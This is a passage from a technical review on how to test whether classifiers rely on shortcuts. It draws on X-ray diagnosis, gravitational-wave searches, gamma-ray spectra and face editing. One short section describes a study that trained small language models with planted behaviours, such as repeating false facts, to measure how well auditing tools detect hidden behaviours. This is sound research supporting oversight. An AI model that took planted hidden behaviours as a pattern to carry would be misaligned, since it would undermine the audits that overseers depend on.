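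They then disabled the head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest diseases. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and in 5.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.340). Disabling three suspicious heads together changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7% of images, respectively (p = 0.532).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the information from the text in many places, so removing a few heads has no specific effect and tests of the output can't reveal the shortcut. That is possible, but the results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. They found the head in a network trained on ordinary photographs, which had never learned to diagnose, and a head that favours high-contrast corners need not affect a later diagnosis. Painting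 over the text showed that the text affects the head's weights. To find out whether it also affects the diagnosis, they could run the diagnostic network on the same painted images and count the changed answers. Only ten diagnoses changed in the first test, so a small effect could also have gone unnoticed.

### Dependence on how the test model was trained

Researchers often test these tools on models with planted behaviours, just as they test attribution methods on planted tags. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the tools' success depends heavily on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. They trained 61 small language models to repeat false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models for each behaviour showed it about equally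 often.

One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on average. When the researchers trained new models to imitate the original models' outputs, success fell to 16.3%, although the new models showed the behaviours about as often. The training method that made one behaviour easiest to identify often did not do the same for another. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

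The percentages come from language models and should not be applied to image classifiers. But the same caution is warranted when a hospital team tests a tool by drawing tubes on its X-rays. The tool might find the drawn tube in a network that the team briefly retrained, but miss a real drain in a network trained from the start on images with drains. The team should plant the cue using the same data and training procedure as for the classifier it wants to check.

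### Cues that nobody has named

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test. Fel and colleagues tested this using chest drains as the shortcut. Half of their 1,152 training X-rays showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so either feature alone was enough to predict the label. They trained only a final linear layer on activations from an existing X-ray network.

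They split the activations into 12,288 units and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. A language model without access to drain labels then examined what each unit highlighted and scored the unit from 0 to 10. When they asked the model about tubes and lines, 24 units scored 8 or more. When they asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung, 38 did. Those 38 included units that highlighted drains, electrode leads, text printed on the image and the image's borders.

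The researchers used these units to find directions in the activations, then retrained the final layer with a penalty on its sensitivity to those directions. They measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain, each present or absent, and reported the lowest. It was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on equal numbers of all four combinations. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%.

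The improvement is evidence that the original classifier relied on drains or something that accompanies them. But each combination had only 25 test patients, so the 95% interval around 56% runs from about 35% to 76%, and the study can't establish that the penalty works better than balanced data. The classifier also still misclassified 44% of patients in its worst group.

The repair also required more prior knowledge than the search, because the researchers had to have thought of drains already. They turned the units into directions by applying them to 600 X-rays that they had balanced using drain labels, and they chose the settings by accuracy on groups defined by drains.

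The autoencoder search found suspect features without anyone naming them first, which concept vectors can't do. It didn't show whether the network relied on the electrode leads, for example, because units only had to separate the classes in the training data to make the list. The list is useful for suggesting features like the leads, which a team can then test for directly without the autoencoder. A list with no suspicious units would provide little reassurance, because the autoencoder may have missed a rare cue.

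## Templates and networks tested on the same signals

Few of the experiments so far compare a trained network with a detector whose features people specified. Searches for gravitational waves allow that comparison. Physicists can calculate the waveform that two merging black holes produce, add it to recorded noise, and run a template search and a network on the same data. They also know that a good detector should respond to a wave whose frequency rises until the merger and that reaches two observatories at almost the same time.

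### Injections and time shifts

An injection is a simulated signal added to real noise. Astronomers know when each one occurs, so they can measure the detection rate, which is the share of injections that a search reports at about the right time. The rate depends heavily on how loud the injections are. In the main public test, a standard template search found only about 4% of the injections, because most were too faint for any of the methods to detect.

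To count false alarms, astronomers need long stretches of noise without signals. They can't shield their instruments from gravitational waves, so they compare data from two observatories, usually those of the American LIGO project at Hanford and Livingston. A wave reaches both within about 10 milliseconds of each other. If astronomers shift one record by a few seconds, a real wave no longer appears in both at once, and any remaining coincidence is accidental. The false-alarm rate for a threshold is the number of accidental coincidences that score above it, divided by the length of the shifted data.

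Each new shift of the same data produces new accidental coincidences. In *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning*, Beveridge, McLeod and colleagues (2026) used 100 shifts to turn one week of data into about a year and a half of background. But shifting only pairs the same noise in new ways, and the scores in their search drifted over the months, so they collected fresh background about every four weeks.

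### The mock-data challenge

Early papers on networks for this task were hard to compare because each used its own data. *MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) reports a challenge that ran six programs on the same four data sets, each a month long. Four of the programs used machine learning. The other two were PyCBC, a matched-filter search with a bank of templates, and a program that looks for bursts of energy common to both detectors.

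The easiest data set had simulated Gaussian noise and signals lasting about a second. The hardest had noise that LIGO recorded in 2019, with signals lasting up to 20 seconds from spinning black holes of 7 to 50 solar masses. Entrants had the code that generates the data, but the organisers kept the final data sets secret and ran the submitted programs themselves.

The organisers converted the detected injections into a sensitive distance, roughly how far away a search can find mergers. It is the radius of a sphere with volume

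V ≈ (V_max / N) Σ (Mᵢ / M_max)^(5/2)

N is the number of injections, V_max is the volume within the greatest distance used, and the sum runs over the detected signals. M is the chirp mass, a combination of the two black holes' masses that largely determines how fast the frequency rises:

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

Heavier pairs emit stronger signals, so the organisers placed them farther away, and the weights compensate for this. A detected pair with a chirp mass of 40 solar masses counts 32 times as much as one with a chirp mass of 10.

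At one false alarm per month, the best networks reached up to 95% of PyCBC's sensitive distance in simulated noise, and the best network in real noise reached 70%. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, that network covered about a third of PyCBC's volume. The gap narrowed when the organisers allowed more false alarms, and above 200 per month some networks beat the traditional searches on some data sets. According to Schäfer and colleagues, the networks' main weaknesses are checking that the two detectors agree and handling long signals.

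### AresGW and the one-second window

The Greek team whose network did best in real noise later improved it and named it AresGW. On the same month of real noise, at one false alarm per month, its sensitive distance was 1,574 megaparsecs (about 5 billion light-years), slightly farther than PyCBC's 1,539. But AresGW found fewer of the injected signals, 2,893 compared with PyCBC's 3,857.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem* (2025), Nagarajan and Messenger explain how both results can be true. The lightest pairs in the test produce a detectable signal for about 12 seconds before they merge, while many heavy pairs produce one for only a second or two. AresGW receives one second of data at a time, so it gets only the end of a long signal and misses many light pairs. *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research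 with current interferometric detectors* (2024) also notes that one-second training inputs were far shorter than the longest signals in the challenge.

The short window even helps with heavy pairs, because a network that hardly responds to long signals has fewer ways to mistake noise for a signal and can use a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate. A template search would gain in the same way if the templates for light pairs were removed from its bank. AresGW was in effect searching a narrower range of masses, and the heavy pairs in that range count most toward the sensitive distance.

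The network used too little of the intended feature. It relied on the end of the signal, which is part of that feature and so isn't a shortcut like the hospital's chest drains.

Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms*, recall that the AresGW team gave no percentage for its lead because the two results were so close. They also note that PyCBC ran in a standard configuration, without tuning for the masses in the test.

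An improved AresGW has since searched real observations. *New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning* (2024) limits the comparison to masses the network had learned well. In that range, AresGW found 34 of 43 published events and eight new candidates. This suggests that it is useful for heavy pairs, but nobody knows for certain which signals real observations contain, so the eight candidates can't be checked the way injections can.

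### Biases in training and testing

Nagarajan and Messenger list 11 connected biases that can make a network learn some signals better than others or make its results look better than they are. The short window is one of them. These four are also instructive:

| Bias | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Too few long examples | If designers draw both masses evenly between 7 and 50 solar masses, only 4.6% of signals last more than 4 seconds and 0.22% more than 8 |
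| Overlapping classes | A very faint injection looks just like noise but has the label "signal", so the network learns from what are in effect wrong labels |
| Too little variety in the noise | Designers can simulate unlimited signals, but the supply of real noise and glitches is limited |
| A misleading measure | The sensitive distance favours a search that neglects light pairs |

If the designers lengthen the window, the network receives long signals whole but still rarely trains on one. Standard networks are also worse at connecting events that are far apart in time.

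### Sage

Nagarajan and Messenger built a network, Sage, to reduce these biases. It receives 12 seconds of data. The signal's frequency is low at first, so Sage samples the early seconds more coarsely than the merger to keep the input small enough to handle. Nagarajan and Messenger left the faintest signals out of the training data and made the noise more varied by randomly pairing stretches from the two detectors. Sage also has to estimate the chirp mass and the time of the merger, which encourages it to learn the shape of the signal.

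They tested several versions on the month of real noise from the challenge:

| Search | Signals found at 10 false alarms per month | Signals found at 1 per month | Sensitive distance at 1 per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 4,364 | 3,857 | 1,539 Mpc |
| AresGW | 3,878 | 2,893 | 1,574 Mpc |
| Sage, best version | 4,760 | 4,290 | 1,638 Mpc |
| Sage without noise spectra from the test month | 4,731 | 3,306 | 1,553 Mpc |
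| Sage with more long signals late in training | 4,280 | 3,341 | 1,519 Mpc |

At one false alarm per month, the best version of Sage found 11.2% more signals than PyCBC and 48% more than AresGW. Sage and PyCBC had 3,344 detections in common, Sage alone found another 946, and PyCBC alone found 513. Sage still did slightly worse on light pairs. The version trained more on long signals found 15.5% more signals than AresGW but had a shorter sensitive distance, so the two measures rank them differently here as well.

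To train the best version of Sage, its designers measured the noise spectrum throughout the test month and reshaped some of the training noise to match. Without those spectra, Sage found 14% fewer signals than PyCBC at one false alarm per month, although it still found 8% more at ten per month. Template searches also estimate the noise spectrum from the data they analyse, so using it is not obviously unfair. A bigger problem is that the designers saved five versions of the network during training and chose the one that found the most signals in the test data. Like choosing a threshold on test data, this makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

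Nagarajan and Messenger add that tuning PyCBC to the masses in the test would probably improve its result for heavy pairs. The 11.2% lead therefore shows that a network can compete with a good template search in real noise, but it doesn't establish which is better.

### Testing what Sage had learned

They also ran several tests to find out why Sage worked. In one, they injected a single signal at a fixed strength into half of 500,000 noise samples, so that only the noise varied. The version trained with the test month's spectra gave the signal higher scores than the version trained without them, even in noise from the period that supplied the training data. They conclude that Sage benefited from a wider variety of noise, not just from familiarity with the test month.

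The test month also contained tens of thousands of known glitches. Comparing Sage's highest score during each glitch with PyCBC's showed that Sage rejected glitches about as well, but one month is too short for firm conclusions.

Finally, they retrained the system without some of its parts. It found far fewer signals when a standard network about the size of AresGW replaced Sage's design, despite the 12-second window. A standard network slightly larger than Sage did even worse after the same number of training steps. Removing the estimates of mass and merger time also reduced the number of signals found.

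These results show which design choices improved the detection rate and how Sage behaves in different noise. They don't directly show how much Sage uses the early part of a signal. The team could test this by removing the first ten seconds of a long injected signal, leaving the noise in place, and measuring how far the score falls.

### How much one month of noise can show

In a one-month test, the one or two loudest noise events determine the threshold for one false alarm per month. Koloniari and colleagues measured how much this affects results for AresGW, using 28 month-long data sets made from the challenge's recorded noise.

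AresGW found between 2,852 and 2,949 signals when only the injections changed, and between 1,668 and 3,470 when only the noise changed. Three of the data sets with different noise started at the same point in the recording and differed mainly in the random time shifts between the detectors. AresGW found 2,892, 2,597 and 2,733 signals in them, a spread about as large as Sage's lead over PyCBC.

Sage and PyCBC ran on the same month of noise, but that doesn't remove the problem, because the noise event that sets one program's threshold may hardly affect the other's. Nagarajan and Messenger repeated Sage's training with different random seeds, but this measures only the variation due to training. They would need to run both searches on many months of noise to establish an 11% difference.

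The variation was much smaller at a higher false-alarm rate. At 100 false alarms per month, AresGW found between 5,167 and 5,462 signals, depending on the noise. The detection threshold at this rate depends on about 100 noise events instead of one or two. However, astronomers would not accept so many false alarms when claiming a discovery.

Koloniari and colleagues also found real gravitational waves in the supposedly signal-free noise. The challenge's organisers had removed only the events in one catalogue, and later searches, including AresGW's, found about ten more in that month. If a detector responded to one of these events, the response was counted as a false alarm and raised the detector's threshold, so a better detector could be penalised more than a worse one. After the team removed these events, AresGW detected an average of 3,471 injections, up from 2,913.

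Time shifts should have protected against this, since they leave each real wave in only one detector at a time. AresGW must therefore have given high scores to some signals that appeared in a single detector. That fits the weakness Schäfer and colleagues had noticed and suggests that AresGW didn't rely enough on agreement between the detectors.

On the challenge's own injections, AresGW found 3,475 signals in the cleaned noise. If Sage's count stayed the same, this would cut its lead over AresGW from 48% to about 23%. AresGW would still be behind PyCBC's original count.

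Koloniari and colleagues prefer the sensitive distance because it varies much less from month to month. In the contaminated noise, AresGW lost 16% of its detections, but its sensitive distance fell by only about 1%. The lost signals must have been mostly light pairs, which contribute little to the distance. The measure is stable partly because the failures that Nagarajan and Messenger criticize barely affect it, so researchers should report both measures, with a breakdown by mass.

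### Networks that receive template output

Several groups now combine the two approaches by running a bank of templates over the data and giving the network the matched-filter outputs. The network can't respond to anything in the data that leaves those outputs unchanged, but it can still misclassify glitches that resemble a template.

Yamamoto, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid algorithm combining matched filtering and convolutional neural networks*, stack the outputs of 256 templates into an image with time on one axis and chirp mass on the other. A signal produces a characteristic pattern across neighbouring templates. On the easiest data set from the challenge, which has simulated noise, their network reached 97% of PyCBC's sensitive distance at one false alarm per month. At 10 and 100 false alarms per month, its sensitive distance was slightly greater than PyCBC's.

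In *Deep learning search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence*, Mobilia, Dal Canton and Guidi (2026) use a similar image but hope to replace the usual test for glitches. That test checks whether each frequency band contributes the expected share of the match. It rejects many glitches but also penalises real signals that differ from the template, for instance because the orbit is not circular.

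In pure Gaussian noise, the network found fewer signals than matched filtering. The paper attributes this to the image, which compresses the template outputs by a factor of about 340. With simulated glitches in 30% of the data, the network did about as well as matched filtering with the glitch test. It did as well or better when the signals included effects missing from the templates. All the noise was simulated, and the glitches had one simple form, so real noise could be harder.

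Mobilia and colleagues also moved the merger by a random amount, up to 0.2 seconds in either direction, to keep the network from learning a shortcut. If the merger had always been at the centre of the image, the network could have learned to check only that position, much as the network in the stars-and-moons experiment learned location.

Beveridge and colleagues tested a hybrid of templates and a network on real data. Every second, their program picks the ten best matches from 97,802 templates, and a network scores how each match changes over time. For pairs with a chirp mass above 25 solar masses, the program was about as sensitive as existing searches. For lighter pairs, it found fewer of the weak and moderate signals. In LIGO's observations from 2019 and 2020, it found 31 of the 63 published events that the researchers considered detectable. It also found one candidate that only one other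 group had reported, and a new candidate with an estimated 63% probability of being real.

Hybrids make it easier to tell what the network responds to, but they haven't yet clearly improved performance in real noise. Experiments by Mobilia and colleagues suggest that hybrids may be most useful for signals that the templates describe poorly.

### Quoting the whole curve

For some sources, such as exploding stars, nobody can calculate a reliable template. Cuoco (2026), in *The Wavelet Detection Filter*, describes a search that looks for short bursts of energy of any shape. A neural network then ranks pairs of bursts from the two detectors. Cuoco trained it on simulated noise and compared it with a fixed formula that measures how well the two bursts agree in time and frequency. These are the shares of injected black-hole pairs that each method found:

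| False alarms allowed | Simulated noise: formula | Simulated noise: network | Real noise: formula | Real noise: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per month | 6% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 per day | 31% | 81% | 9% | 32% |
| 10 per day | 54% | 87% | 63% | 95% |
| 100 per day | 78% | 89% | 85% | 98% |

In real noise, the network found 95% of these signals at ten false alarms per day, but at one per month it found none of the 3,915 injections, of these or any other kind. Reporting only one of these results would make the search look either almost perfect or useless. At ten false alarms per day, the network could still pass candidates on to a slower check. The AUC would not show this drop in detections, because it depends mostly on false-alarm rates far too high for a search of this kind.

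The results in simulated noise would not have revealed it either. At ten false alarms per day, the network did better in real noise than in simulated noise, which does not indicate what happens at lower false-alarm rates.

Cuoco analysed only 2.16 days of LIGO's public data and used time shifts to extend them to 1,082 days of background. At one false alarm per month, about 36 background events score above the threshold. But a very loud glitch can pair with other glitches in many shifts, so those 36 events may come from a few glitches. A longer recording might give a better or worse result. Researchers should publish the whole curve and say how much unshifted data it comes from.

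These percentages can't be compared with the 4% that PyCBC found in the challenge. Cuoco's injections were much louder, with a combined signal-to-noise ratio of 8 to 100, while at least a third of the challenge's signals were below 4.

### Gamma-ray spectra

Physics also specifies the intended features for identifying radioactive materials. Each isotope emits gamma rays at fixed energies, which appear as peaks, or lines, in the spectrum. Caesium-137 has a strong line at 662 keV, and cobalt-60 has two, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV. Specialists can compare a network's attribution map with a table of known lines, without planting a feature in the data.

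Template methods compare the whole spectrum with stored examples, much as the warhead detectors do. Adaptive methods learn from examples which parts of the spectrum to use. In a 2019 comparison using simulated spectra for different distances and measuring times, the adaptive methods were more accurate. The result doesn't show how well either kind would work with a real detector that differs from the simulation.

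Later researchers checked explanation methods on a network trained to find radioactive sources in simulated city surveys. SHAP and LIME identified the relevant parts of the spectrum especially well. These results are more encouraging than those for photographs, perhaps because an energy channel means the same thing in every spectrum, while a pixel's meaning varies between photographs.

An attribution score outside the lines can still be correct. Suppose the channel at 662 keV records 150 counts and similar channels on either side record 100. A good network subtracts the neighbouring counts to estimate that the line contributes 50. The neighbouring channels then act as suppressor variables, and a correct attribution map may give them large negative scores.

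Another team trained a network on simulated spectra, and it classified real ones with 75% accuracy. After the team tuned it on 64 labelled real spectra, its accuracy rose to 96%. The tuned network also relied on features that people could recognise more easily than those used by a network trained only on real spectra. A network can learn the lines from many clean simulated examples, then learn how the detector distorts them from a few real measurements.

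## Edited images and transfers between hospitals

Physicists can calculate the signal from a gravitational wave or a gamma-ray line and add it to real data. There is no formula for how pneumonia looks on a chest X-ray, but image generators can now add convincing signs of it to a real one, and a tester can then see which of a classifier's answers change. An older test is to measure the classifier's errors on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training images.

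Editing an image is meant to change only one property, whereas moving a classifier to another hospital changes the patients, scanners, labels and treatment habits all at once. A change in the error rate after a move therefore has several possible explanations.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor for chest X-rays. The user supplies a real X-ray and a short text such as "right upper lobe mass". The editor adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step, guided by the text. The team built the editor from two existing image generators without training either further.

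The team took 100 X-rays with no recorded disease and used the editor to make eight versions of each, every one meant to show a different finding. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the 800 edited images without knowing which finding an image was meant to show. They judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the findings were visible in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. Emphysema was visible in 76% and lung nodules in 70%, so the team dropped those two.

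They then ran four published classifiers on normal X-rays and on edited copies, and measured how many percentile points each prediction rose. In all four, adding one disease changed the predictions for others. Ark+, a large pretrained model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. ElixrB's predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points when the editor added a different finding. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another, which would work in training because very sick patients often have several.

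### Side effects of the editor

That conclusion assumes that the editor added only what the prompt described, but it often added other changes too. The readers found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other prompts. A classifier is correct if it reports an enlarged heart in the images where the readers found one.

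The side effect probably can't explain all the rises in predictions, because the reported rises are medians. If the editor enlarged the heart in 40% of images, a perfect classifier would raise its heart prediction only in those, so the median change would be about zero. A large median rise therefore needs another cause, unless the editor also enlarged many hearts by too little for the readers to call them abnormal. This argument fails for the images with fluid in the lungs, because nearly all of those hearts were enlarged. Hernia predictions are clearer evidence of another cause, because they rose when the editor added fluid in the lungs, even though the readers rarely found unrequested, unrelated diseases.

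Even there, a rise in the hernia prediction could come from the fluid, from the enlarged heart that came with it, or from traces of the editing that people can't see. Such traces might explain why both of the large pretrained models tended to predict fluid in the lungs whatever the editor had added. To control for them, the team could put normal X-rays through the editor with a text asking for a normal X-ray, and subtract any rise that this causes. The team could also repeat the analysis using only the images in which the readers found the requested disease and nothing else.

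Percentiles can also exaggerate the effect. If a classifier gives most healthy people a hernia probability close to zero, a tiny increase can move one person past thousands of others in rank, even though that person's probability is still far below the threshold.

### Retraining on edited images

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new classifier on real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mixed with edited copies. They compared it with an existing classifier trained on the same collection without edits. PadChest, from a hospital in Spain, was new to both:

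| AUC | NIH: real images only | NIH: with edited images | PadChest: real images only | PadChest: with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

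The gains were mostly much smaller on the images from Spain than on the NIH images, but the classifier still improved on five of the six findings. When the team repeated the editing test, adding one disease had far less effect on the new classifier's predictions for the others. That is weak evidence by itself, because the classifier had trained on images from the same editor. The results from Spain are more convincing because they use only real X-rays.

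However, they don't show why the new classifier was better. Training on edited images may have broken the false links between diseases, or it may just have supplied more examples of rare findings such as hernia, drawn by a generator that had learned from another hospital's X-rays. Each edited image was also supposed to show exactly one disease, so the classifier learned a new false link and now tended to miss a disease when another was present.

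### Blacking out the organ

A simpler edit is to hide the part of the image that a doctor would examine. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on five versions of 93,203 X-rays from PadChest. They left one version complete. In two others they blacked out the lungs, either along their outline or with the rectangle around them. In the last two they kept only the lungs or only that rectangle.

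Every network beat chance on new images masked the same way. With the whole rectangle blacked out, a network still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so the margins of the image contained predictive information beyond those three facts.

Like a successful probe, this shows that the information is available, but not that a network trained on complete images uses it. A more relevant result is that the networks trained on complete images did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible. For some diseases, they were near chance on the lungs alone.

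This is partly because blacking out the lungs leaves some legitimate evidence in place, since the heart lies between the lungs and fluid can collect just outside their outline. But a radiology resident who examined images with the lungs or the rectangle removed identified only 2 of the 35 diseases that were present, so the networks must have used something that the resident could not. However, black shapes are also unlike anything in normal training images and may disturb a network in ways unrelated to shortcuts.

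The same test on 1,345 photographs of the retina gave roughly the results one would expect from networks that rely on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the disc. The AUC was 0.68 on complete photographs and 0.78 with only the disc visible. It fell to 0.58 without the disc, and to 0.44 without the rectangle around it.

Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible circle in the glaucoma images and left the healthy ones unchanged. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0, so it had evidently learned to treat a large circle as a sign of disease. A large disc alone means little, because the sign of glaucoma is the size of the hollow in the disc relative to the whole disc. A network trained on complete photographs might not learn this shortcut, because no black border outlines the disc in them. But the result shows that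 masking can miss a shortcut inside the region that doctors use.

### Editing faces one feature at a time

Photographs of faces allow finer edits, because generators trained on them have internal settings that each control something fairly specific, such as the height of the eyebrows or the light on the skin. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use this to test classifiers that detect eyeglasses. Their program, Detect, works in four steps:

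- It generates a face and uses the classifier's gradient to find the settings most likely to affect the output.
- It changes these settings one at a time and generates the face again.
- It keeps each setting that lowers the classifier's score by at least 40%.
- A model that handles both images and text compares the two faces and judges whether the glasses changed or something irrelevant did.

Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy differed widely in the share of influential settings that concerned the glasses. The share was 65% for a convolutional network with 99.7% accuracy but only 41% for a vision transformer with 99.2% accuracy, although the team had chosen the transformer for its reported resistance to shortcuts. The transformer responded to face width and lighting, and the convolutional network to eyebrows and clothing.

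These percentages give every setting equal weight, and the settings are not fully separate. Changing the glasses can also alter the eyebrows a little, and Chen and colleagues count such a change as relevant. RoentMod has the same problem with enlarged hearts, but a mistake is easier to notice in a face. Chen and colleagues leave out the relevance step in fields such as medicine, where judging relevance takes expert knowledge.

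### Locating a suspected shortcut

Some tools try to locate shortcuts in medical images, including ones people can't see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, test whether a diagnostic network relies on signs of the patient's sex. They compare it with two others: one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced between men and women, and one trained to recognise sex. For each network, they rank the regions of the image by average attribution. The tested network may be using signs of sex in those regions if its ranking differs from the balanced network's in the same way as the sex network's does.

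In one experiment, 99.5% of the training X-rays with fluid around the lungs came from women, and 99.5% of those without it came from men. With this training data, the correlation between the two differences was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and how the researchers divided up the image. The correlation fell towards zero as they balanced the training data.

A probe would not have revealed this, because it predicted the patient's sex about equally well from one biased network (AUC 0.92) and from the balanced one (AUC 0.91), although the biased network was much less accurate on its worst group of patients. The ranking method still requires somebody to suspect that sex is the problem and supply the labels. It also depends on attribution maps, and two networks can use the same region in different ways.

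Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combine more than 20 detection methods in *ShortKit-ML*, most of which share the probe's weakness. They tested 12 of the methods on artificial activations. Three flagged a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but this rule would miss the weakest shortcut, which only five methods flagged. On two collections of real chest X-rays, between two and five of the ten more trustworthy methods flagged the patient's sex.

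### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested transfer between hospitals using 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

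The network did no worse in Indiana than at either of the hospitals it was trained on, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 for NIH patients alone. Its skill only appeared to drop because the combined AUC was inflated by the difference in pneumonia rates: 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital, without looking at them, gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could recognise the hospital in more than 99.9% of images from either place, partly from metal tokens that technicians put beside the patient to mark left or right.

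Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing training groups that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

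The networks scored higher on images from the hospitals they were trained on when the hospital was a better predictor of the disease. On images from Indiana, the networks trained on unbalanced groups all scored below the one trained on the balanced group. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop in performance, because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease.

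Networks trained at a single hospital gave mixed results. The NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Neither fell significantly in Indiana, but the collection there had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the interval for the NIH network ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the comparison could have missed a substantial drop.

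### Matching the patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts within a single hospital. Their network detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The model of scanner was also predictable from the X-rays, with an AUC of 1.00. A model given only facts such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, and not the image, predicted fractures better than the network, with an AUC of 0.89.

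The researchers then chose patients without fractures who resembled those with fractures. Matching them by age and sex left the network's AUC at 0.76. Matching them by weight, pain and recent falls as well lowered it to 0.67, and adding the hospital's own variables lowered it to 0.52, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.58. The network therefore did about as well as chance once these facts no longer distinguished the two groups.

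Matching also makes the test harder even for a network that uses the intended features, because elderly patients who have just fallen may have worn or bruised hips that look more like fractures. A network that recognised fractures well should still do better than chance. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's hip-fracture network, its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, but they had fewer variables to match, so the test was less strict.

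The problem returned on a larger scale with COVID-19, because many training sets combined COVID-19 images from one source with other images from a different source. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks trained this way had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. They also swapped the letters that mark left and right between a COVID-19 X-ray and a non-COVID-19 one. This shifted the networks' outputs, which linked at least part of the drop to those letters.

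### The same patients in training and test

Performance can drop sharply even without a new hospital. Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, trained a network to recognise 15 conditions in photographs of the retina. On their test set, the AUC was between 0.95 and 0.997 for every condition. On 68 cases from a clinic, the network got 44 right (64.7%, Clopper–Pearson interval 52% to 76%).

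The AUC and the accuracy are different measures, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but the detection rates also suggest that the network did worse in the clinic. It recognised 93% of the normal eyes in the test set but only 20 of the 35 in the clinic (57%, interval 39% to 74%).

One cause was the way the team had divided the data. They had split it by image, so photographs of one patient could appear in both training and test sets. To measure the effect, they identified probable repeat patients from the pattern of blood vessels in the retina, kept each patient's images together, and trained again. They report the macro-F1 score, which is the average over all conditions of

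F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

It fell from 0.931 to 0.623, while the average AUC fell only from 0.976 to 0.934.

The damage doesn't show in the AUC because several of the conditions are rare. Suppose 18 of 4,000 images show a condition, and a network finds 16 of them but also flags 40 others. Its detection rate is 89% and its false-positive rate is 1%, so its AUC could still be excellent. But its F1 is 32/74, or 0.43, because most of its flags are wrong. The rarest conditions in the study had F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.42 once the patients were separated.

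Vasilev and colleagues suggest three more causes for the poor result in the clinic: a different mix of patients, poorer images and shortcuts. They estimate that the mix alone could account for 8 to 12 percentage points of the drop in accuracy, because half of the clinic's patients had normal eyes, compared with a fifth in the test set. That estimate seems too high. The test set's detection rates were between 90% and 95% for every category, so a different mix would leave the overall accuracy in about the same range. As an example of a shortcut, the network may have learned to detect blur, because a cataract blurs the photograph.

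They also raise the possibility of unfamiliar cameras, but report elsewhere that the 68 cases came from the same institution and devices as the training data. The clinic result therefore doesn't test transfer to a new hospital, which could be harder still.

### Drops without shortcuts, and shortcuts without drops

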